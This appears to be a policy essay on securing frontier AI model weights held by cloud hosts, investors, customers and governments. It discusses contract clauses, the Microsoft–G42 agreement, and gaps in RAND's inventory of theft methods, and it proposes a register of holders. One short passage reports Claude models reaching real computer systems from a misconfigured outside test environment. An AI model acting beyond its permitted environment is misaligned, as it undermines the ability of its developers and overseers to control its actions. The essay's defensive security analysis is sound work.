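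Section 1513 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 directs the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI it buys, covering risks such as theft and tampering, and to apply it through contracts. This could eventually lead to a real flow-down clause, requiring contractors and their hosts to protect weights to a set standard. The clause would apply only to companies that sell AI to the department, and perhaps only to the versions they sell.

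Most of these texts are about unauthorized access, transfer or theft. They still matter when a partner receives a copy, because stealing the weights from the partner is unauthorized. But a developer that sends its weights to a poorly protected company has authorized that transfer. Except perhaps in the EU, none of these laws clearly requires the developer to check the recipient's security first.

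### Microsoft's agreement with G42

Governments can contribute to private contracts on security. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in Abu Dhabi's G42 in April 2024, the two companies also signed a binding assurance agreement on security and responsible use, which they developed in consultation with the American and Emirati governments.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters the following month that a later phase of the partnership could involve exporting advanced chips and model weights. He said Microsoft was considering a "vault within a vault", a separate part of a data centre with restricted physical access, because it could not yet keep weights encrypted while a model was running. If G42 broke its promises, Microsoft could seek damages through arbitration in London.

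The choice of London means Microsoft would not have to sue a powerful Emirati company in an Emirati court. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser. If G42 promised to warn Microsoft about government demands, Microsoft would therefore be relying on a company led by a senior member of that government.

The companies have not published the full agreement, so it is unclear which security standard G42 must meet, who audits it and whether it must delete anything when the partnership ends. There is no public evidence that G42 has received frontier weights on systems it controls. In November 2025 Microsoft said that it was using its chips in the UAE to provide access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. This suggests that copies of weights are in the country but under Microsoft's control.

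The agreement seems stronger than an ordinary commercial contract because the US government can refuse export licences for chips if G42 breaks it. Refusing licences would not recover a copied model, but G42 has a strong reason to comply because it needs a continuing supply of chips.

### What a complete clause would contain

No published contract for frontier weights contains all the terms a developer would want. The table lists ten such terms. All of them would bind a private holder that signed the contract, but a government with jurisdiction over the holder could override most of them.

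| Term | What the holder must do | Could a government override it? |
|---|---|---|
| Named systems | Keep the weights only on listed machines and accounts at listed sites | Yes, by ordering a copy for itself |
| Security level | Meet a specified standard on all of those systems | Partly, for example by forbidding stronger encryption |
| Key control | Run the model with keys that the developer can withdraw | Yes, though it may need a separate order against the developer |
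| Access logs | Record logins and outgoing data, and send the developer a live copy | Yes, by keeping its own access secret |
| Audit | Let the developer or an agreed outsider inspect and test the systems | Yes, at classified sites or through a secrecy order |
| Breach notice | Tell the developer about a suspected loss within hours | Usually only for a limited time |
| Notice of legal demands | Warn the developer before complying, and contest weak orders | Yes, through a secrecy order |
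| Onward transfer | Share nothing without written consent, and bind every approved recipient to the same terms | Yes, by ordering delivery |
| Change of control | Warn the developer before a sale, and delete the weights if it objects | Sometimes, for example through a bankruptcy court |
| Deletion with proof | Delete every copy when the contract ends, and certify it under penalty | Yes, by ordering the holder to preserve evidence |

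The contract should list the required controls, such as limits on outgoing data and approval by two people for any export, and specify who tests them. Naming a security level is not enough because, for example, nobody issues certificates for RAND's SL4.

The defence clause's 72-hour deadline would be too long for reporting a breach. A 10-gigabit link could move a one-terabyte model more than 300 times in that period. Prompt notice matters most when the developer can act on it, such as by withdrawing a key before a thief uses an encrypted copy. Live logs are better still because the developer does not have to wait for the holder to notice the breach.

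A recent incident at Anthropic shows why a developer should not depend on its partners to report problems. A few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models they had not been assigned, including Mythos Preview. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026, after the route had been open for several weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company contained the incident within 90 minutes, and nobody took any weights. If the contractors had been copying files, closing their access would not have recovered the copies.

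A contract cannot override a secrecy order, but a notice clause can require the third party holding the weights to ask the court for permission to tell the developer, and to disclose the order once the secrecy ends. It helps more if the developer controls the decryption keys through confidential computing, because investigators then probably need the developer's cooperation to read the weights.

Two of the terms can also conflict with other duties. A holder that deletes weights after a breach may destroy evidence. The defence clause requires contractors to keep images of affected systems for at least 90 days, and those images could contain the weights. A good contract would let the holder keep such images only in encrypted form, on a listed system, until a fixed date.

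A government that receives weights as a customer can agree to the same terms, but the developer will find them harder to enforce. The government may refuse outside inspectors at a classified site, and a court may award the developer only money if the government keeps its copy. The developer's best protection is to negotiate terms for encryption key control and deletion before it delivers the weights.

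### Cost, bargaining power and proof of deletion

Strict security terms are expensive. Suppose the required controls and audits cost a holder $2 million a year. A cloud company with a $100 million contract can afford that, but a customer paying $1 million for its own installation cannot. The cost may therefore limit private installations to large companies, which is a loss for smaller customers that need to keep data on their own machines. But most of them could use the model on a well-protected cloud instead, and a customer that cannot afford to guard frontier weights probably should not have them. Older or weaker models could come with less strict terms.

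Bargaining power is a more serious obstacle. The Defense Department can insist on its clause because its suppliers want its money. A developer that needs a host's chips has much less leverage, especially if the host is also a major investor and sells the developer's models. Large cloud companies usually offer standard terms and limit what they will pay for a breach, often to about a year's fees, which would be tiny compared with the value of a frontier model.

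Developers have some leverage. Anthropic uses several cloud companies and could give more work to those that accept better terms. It can also be strict with smaller partners. After Claude models reached real computer systems from a misconfigured outside test environment, the company asked everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt new practices. Those listed in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) include a sealed test environment, checks before every evaluation and live monitoring. Outside cyber tests resumed only once the practices were in place. These partners could use a model but did not hold a copy of it, so Anthropic could cut off their access.

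That approach is unlikely to work on Amazon or Google. A law requiring every holder of frontier weights to meet the same minimum standard would help developers that cannot negotiate one. It would also stop hosts from competing for business by offering weaker terms. The government would have to update the standard regularly, and the defence experience suggests it should pay for independent checks rather than trust holders' own scores.

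Nobody can prove that a holder has deleted every copy of the weights. But a deletion certificate makes a named executive responsible for a specific statement, and a contract can set a large penalty if that statement is false. Good records also narrow the search for remaining copies. If the logs show that the weights were only ever on 12 listed systems, an inspector can check those systems and their backups.

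Key control offers better evidence, because the developer can withdraw the only key without finding the files. This fails if anyone copied the weights while the model was running or kept the key. A developer unwilling to accept that risk should offer the recipient API access instead of a copy.

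## Whether inventories of theft methods undercount authorized access

A contract can protect a partner's copy of the weights only if the developer has recognized the partner as a risk. A developer that plans its security from a list of theft methods might overlook such risks, because a cloud host, a new owner or a court can get the weights without anyone stealing them. RAND's 2024 inventory is the natural list to test because Google DeepMind and others already describe their security in RAND's terms.

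### How RAND built its inventory

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, including eight in information security. Another 12 were security specialists from government and industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two were experts on insider threats. None of these groups was made up of lawyers or people who negotiate investments, though some of the experts may have known about such deals.

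The researchers collected possible attack vectors from the literature and the interviews. They included a vector if it met any one of three conditions:

- They found evidence that somebody had used it successfully against a real system.
- Most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely to work.
- Several experts testified that attackers had used it, although the evidence was not public.

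This produced 38 vectors in nine categories, from attacks on outdated software to a military takeover. The experts then helped RAND score how feasible each vector was for each of its five classes of attacker. Scores run from 1 (up to a 20 per cent chance of success) to 5 (more than 80 per cent), in steps of 20 percentage points.

Each score is for one operation against an average technology company with only basic security (SL1). RAND counts a method as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker does not obtain them.

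RAND used the scores to assign defences to security levels. A defence against a vector goes into the lowest level whose matching attacker class scored above 1. For example, if a vector scores 1 for OC2 and 2 for OC3, the defence belongs in SL3. RAND then adjusted the levels in discussion with the experts.

### The entries that involve authorized access

Two of the 38 entries directly concern access that the developer allows. RAND lists both under human intelligence, the category for attacks that work through people.

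In an "organizational leverage attack", an attacker gains financial or legal power over a developer and uses it to get access. An investment or grant may look innocent at first. An investor might promote a collaboration that gives another institution legitimate access, and the developer may never realize anything is wrong. RAND's example is Huawei, which the US Justice Department accused of using its legitimate business with American companies to steal trade secrets.

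"Organizationally approved access" is access that at least some of the developer's leaders know about and cooperate with. Somebody may pay the developer for it, often secretly. RAND's example is Carnivore, a wiretap tool that the FBI used with court authorization to monitor internet traffic in the late 1990s and early 2000s. The example fits oddly, because an internet provider that obeys a court is not selling access. The entry therefore groups secret sales with court orders, even though a developer can refuse a sale but usually not a court order.

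Three other entries overlap with authorized access. The table gives the scores for all five from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additional copies that are less secure | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Organizationally approved access | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Vendors with access to information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Organizational leverage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
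| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The entry on vendors covers thieves who reach an organization's data through a company that works for it. In one of RAND's examples, attackers broke into the US Office of Personnel Management's systems with a password or similar credential stolen from a subcontractor. A developer that keeps its weights with a cloud host is exposed in the same way.

The entry on additional copies applies even more directly to partners. RAND warns that thieves can take the weights from a less secure copy even when the rest of the system is well protected. Such a copy could be a forgotten backup or one the developer deliberately sent to a customer.

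Military takeover is the entry closest to a government seizure, but it involves force instead of a legal order. On the day of Myanmar's coup in 2021, the army sent armed soldiers into data centres across the country and held resisting employees at gunpoint.

RAND acknowledges that most of its analysis of states assumes a foreign country is trying to take the weights secretly. It warns that security will be much harder for developers in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for domestic operations. The scores for OC4 and OC5 therefore mostly apply to foreign spies rather than a developer's own government.

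### The 2026 inventory

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted RAND's inventory to protect the know-how behind AI models. They consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten separately. To decide which vectors to list, they asked whether each one:

1. directly helps an attacker to learn the secret
2. is feasible
3. needs different defences from the other vectors
4. differs from the 2024 version or needs changes to suit know-how
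5. is something security professionals can clearly tell apart from the rest.

Their list has 44 vectors in the same nine categories. It keeps organizational leverage attacks, vendors with access, additional copies and military takeover, but has no entry called "organizationally approved access".

Inventories of theft methods may undercount authorized access because their definition of an unauthorized transfer might not cover one that the developer's leaders approve. They may also treat approved access as needing no separate defences and merge it with another entry.

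The omission matters less for model weights than it might seem. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues intended their levels to build on the 2024 ones, not replace them, so an organization that follows both studies would still have the older entry. The new list adds an entry for risks from former employees, which is relevant to licence-and-hire deals such as Microsoft's with Inflection.

### Are any routes missing?

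RAND could have undercounted authorized access by leaving routes out, describing them too briefly, scoring them too low or offering no defences against them. Each of these faults would need a different correction, so it helps to test for them separately.

Most of the routes have at least a partial match among RAND's 38 entries.

| Authorized route | Closest entry | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
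| Copies for researchers and customers | Additional, less secure copies | Well, if somebody steals the copy from the recipient |
| Cloud hosting | Vendors with access to information | Well, if thieves attack the host, but less well if the host itself misuses the copy |
| An investor's licence | Organizational leverage attacks | Partly, because RAND describes pressure and not an agreed right |
| Purchase of the developer | Organizational leverage attacks | Poorly, because an owner can simply give instructions |
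| An order from a court or agency | Organizationally approved access | Poorly, because only the Carnivore example involves one |

The real omissions are purchases of the developer and legal orders, which have no entries of their own, though RAND gives examples of both under other headings. Its entry on suppliers' equipment describes how American and German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and gained access to dozens of countries' classified information over several decades.

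RAND also notes that governments may require suppliers by law to weaken their security. Its entry on devices outside the office describes a NASA employee whom US border officials detained and pressured to let them search his work phone. A security team checking its defences against the list of 38 could easily miss these powers unless it already knew about them.

### Are the descriptions too brief?

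This criticism is the easiest to confirm. RAND describes approved access in two sentences and organizational leverage in a short paragraph, with one example of each. Its entry on compromised services and equipment has ten examples.

Neither entry includes an example from AI, although Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI was well known by 2024. A security team reading about approved access would not learn who should approve a transfer, what to require of the recipient or how to respond to a request from a court.

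RAND had some reason to be brief about authorized access. It was cataloguing methods of theft, and many of the best examples happened after it published. These include the sale of xAI, the Pentagon's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic and the European Commission's new power to demand access to weights. Even so, the inventory is incomplete for anyone using it now.

### Are the scores too low?

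Both entries already have the maximum score of 5 for OC5, the most capable attackers, so those scores cannot be too low. Of the 38 entries, 20 have a 5 in that column. For OC4, both entries score 3, one point below bribery and extortion.

These scores are also less certain than they look. RAND reports that the experts held widely varying views on human intelligence and agreed less about OC4 and OC5 than about weaker attackers. Because of this disagreement, it would be hard to tell whether a score of 3 should have been a 4.

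Whether the scores for amateurs are accurate depends on the developer. In February 2023, a person with a suitable academic affiliation could apply to Meta for the LLaMA weights at almost no cost. If Meta approved more than a fifth of such applications, a score of 1 was too low for Meta. The same score seems reasonable for a developer that never sends its weights to strangers.

More fundamentally, RAND ranks attackers by their money, skill and infrastructure, which works badly for buyers and courts. Its top category, OC5, has a budget of up to $1 billion, far less than Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI. A prosecutor might spend less on a warrant application than the $1,000 available to an amateur hacker, but the warrant carries legal authority that no hacker has.

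The scores also measure whether somebody who wants the weights could get closer to them, not how often developers hand over copies voluntarily. A cloud host that has signed a contract to run a model has a close to 100 per cent chance of receiving a copy, with no attacker involved. It therefore seems wrong to call the scores too low, because they measure exposure to attacks and authorized access mostly raises other questions.

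### Has RAND left the routes without defences?

Under RAND's rule, defences against approved access should start at SL3 and defences against organizational leverage at SL4. RAND's recommendations include relevant measures at those levels, and one at a lower level.

| Level | Measures that affect authorized access |
|---|---|
| SL2 | The security team reviews all new vendors and suppliers |
| SL3 | Suppliers that could reach sensitive material must be as secure as the developer |
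| SL3 | No third-party service has access to the weights |
| SL3 | Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each deliberate copy of the full weights, and no more than 20 people can make one |
| SL4 | The developer vets its investors to prevent pressure on its security |
| SL4 | Third parties never get access to the weights, and employees know how to report suspected violations |
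| SL4 | The security team can veto decisions that may weaken security, even commercially important ones |

RAND suggests vetting investors using the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's guidelines on foreign ownership, control or influence. RAND also suggests that employees could go to the FBI if a senior official of the developer might be involved in wrongdoing.

These are substantial defences, so it would be unfair to claim that RAND ignored the problem. But they have two important gaps.

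The SL4 rule on third parties is a ban, which gives little guidance to a developer that has already decided to share its weights. RAND lists installation at a separate organization as one of the five settings in which a developer needs to protect a model, yet a developer that puts its model on a customer's machine would seem to break the rule. RAND also suspected that standard cloud services could not meet SL4's requirements for isolating the weights. Anthropic and OpenAI depend on large cloud companies, so they need rules for what a partner may do with a copy of the weights, in addition to the ban.

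The other gap is that most of the measures depend on the cooperation of the developer's leaders or the police. A new owner can replace the executive who has to approve copies and remove the security team's veto. Reporting a transfer to the FBI does not help if the FBI obtained the warrant for it. RAND's measures for SL1 to SL4 include no procedure for responding to a legal order.

RAND limited its study to steps that developers can take themselves and left out government action, which explains why it did not propose merger rules or limits on warrants. This does not fully explain the lack of a procedure for legal orders, because a developer could write one without government help. The procedure could name the lawyer who checks the order, require the developer to offer an inspection before offering a copy, and have the security team prepare any files the developer must deliver.

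### Why two entries are not 5 per cent of the risk

Authorized access accounts for two of RAND's 38 entries, or about 5 per cent. That share depends on how finely RAND divided the other methods, so it is almost no evidence of how serious RAND considered the problem.

For example, the number of entries for running unauthorized code fell from four in RAND's 2024 inventory to three in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' inventory, while the number for unusual ways into data or networks rose from three to nine. The danger from each kind of attack did not change in proportion to these counts.

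A single entry can also cover a method that people use constantly or almost never. Estimating the method's share of the risk requires knowing how often people use it, how often they get a usable copy and how much harm follows.

Suppose thieves try one method 50 times a year and get a usable copy of the weights in 1 per cent of attempts, an average of 0.5 copies a year. Suppose also that developers sign three licences a year and deliver a copy under 90 per cent of them, an average of 2.7 copies a year. Licensing would then create more than five times as many new copies as the theft method, although each has one entry in the inventory.

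The comparison changes if one counts harmful outcomes. If every thief misuses the model but only 2 per cent of licensees lose or misuse theirs, theft leads to 0.5 harmful outcomes a year, about nine times as many as licensing, which leads to about 0.05. The two would lead to the same number if roughly 19 per cent of licensees lost or misused their copies.

These figures are invented, but they show that the number of entries is irrelevant to the answer and the number of copies is not enough to determine it. The most important figure is how often authorized recipients lose or misuse the weights, and nobody publishes it.

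### The case for an undercount

Both leaks that RAND cites, from Meta and Mistral, began with people or companies that the developer had allowed to have the model. If the public record is representative, developers should worry at least as much about authorized recipients as about hackers.

Authorized access also takes fewer steps than most theft. A thief may have to trick an employee, gain wider access to the network, find the weights and then copy them unnoticed. If each of these four steps has an 80 per cent chance of success, the theft has about a 41 per cent chance of succeeding. An approved recipient may just get a download link, along with the software and support needed to run the model. Because RAND scores individual steps, a 5 for approved access can imply a much higher chance of obtaining the weights than a 5 for social engineering.

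Better security at the developer widens this difference. RAND's scores assume basic security. A developer that reaches SL3 or SL4 should be much harder to steal from, but the same improvements do little to stop a transfer that its management wants to make. Authorized access will therefore make up a larger share of the remaining risk, even if the number of partners stays the same. The share will grow faster if developers keep adding cloud hosts and government customers.

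RAND's method of collecting attack vectors probably also biased its list towards theft. The researchers looked for evidence of successful attacks, which security companies and journalists regularly publish. The contract for a licence to use a model is confidential, and a surveillance order may leave no public trace. RAND did accept experts' testimony about secret methods, but it mainly interviewed people in security and AI, who may know little about mergers or court orders.

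### The case against an undercount

As Nevo argued, the two leaks are weak evidence about closely guarded models. Two cases are also too few to show what share of losses begin with authorized recipients. If only half of all losses did, there would still be a one-in-four chance that both known cases did.

The known cases are also a biased sample. A leak on 4chan is public immediately, whereas a spy agency that steals a model has strong reason to keep the theft secret. RAND notes that most sophisticated intrusions go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew about had never become public. If there had been ten secret thefts, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of having come to light by now, there would be about a 60 per cent chance that the public knew of none of them.

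Another objection is that a lawful transfer may not be a security failure. OpenAI, for example, agreed to let Microsoft use its models and received billions of dollars of investment. If a list of attacks included every licence and cloud contract, a security team could no longer tell from it what to prevent.

Much of the harm that follows an authorized transfer comes through methods already on RAND's list. A thief who targets a cloud host needs a stolen password, unpatched software or a bribed employee. The insider who leaked Mistral's model worked for a Mistral customer, not for Mistral itself. RAND's inventory covers these cases if somebody applies it to every organization that has a copy.

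This last argument seems right. RAND's list is a reasonably good guide to how people steal weights, but a developer cannot use it to find out which organizations have a copy of its weights, which have a right to one and which governments could demand one. Those answers differ for every developer and change with every contract, so adding three or four entries for mergers and court orders would make the list more complete without supplying them.

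### A register of holders, rights and legal powers

A developer could keep a register of this information alongside the inventory. The EU's Code of Practice already asks companies to record the devices and locations where they store their weights. A fuller register would also list organizations that have rights but no known copy, and the authorities that could compel each organization to act.

The table is an example for an imaginary American developer.

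| Organization | Does it have a copy? | What may it do with the model? | Who could order it to hand over a copy? | How does its access end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Yes, in the United States | Anything | US courts and agencies | It does not, but a new owner could take control |
| A cloud host | Yes, in the United States and Germany | Run the model for customers | US and German authorities | The developer withdraws the key |
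| An investor | Unknown | Use the model in its own products until 2032 | US authorities, if it has a copy | The licence expires, but deletion is uncertain |
| A government laboratory | Yes, on an isolated network | Run the model for its staff | Its own government | Somebody on site deletes the files |
| A British evaluator | No | Test the model on the developer's servers | Nobody, since it has only notes and results | The developer closes the account |

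Separate columns for copies and rights prevent the common mistakes of assuming that a party with broad rights has a copy of the weights, or that a party with a copy may use it freely. The investor has broad rights, but nobody has established whether it has the files. The cloud host certainly has the files, but may use them only to serve customers. The "unknown" entry is useful because it shows the developer what to ask the investor, which is whether it has a copy.

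The developer would then apply RAND's inventory to each holder. It might find that the laboratory is well protected against remote hackers but has too many administrators who can copy files. For the cloud host, it might worry more about stolen passwords and the data centre in Germany.

At SL3, several people already have to approve each deliberate copy. They could keep the register current by refusing to approve a copy until it has an entry. The developer should also check the register when a holder gets a new owner, opens a data centre in another country or becomes subject to a new law. For example, a host that moves a copy from Ireland to India may change which courts have jurisdiction over it, even if the contract stays the same.

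The register should list authorities' legal powers to order access, as well as the orders the developer knows about, because a court may have forbidden the host to mention an order. The developer can still record that German authorities could serve one, and decide whether the copy in Germany is worth that risk.

The register would be sensitive because it would show a thief which holder to attack and investigators which company to approach. RAND already recommends at SL4 that developers restrict information about how they protect their weights. Only a few people should see the full register, and partners would need only the parts that concern them.

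It would also miss any copy that a holder made secretly or failed to report. An auditor could catch some of these by comparing the developer's register with the holders' storage records. If a copy appeared in only one of the two, the developer and the holder would have to explain why.
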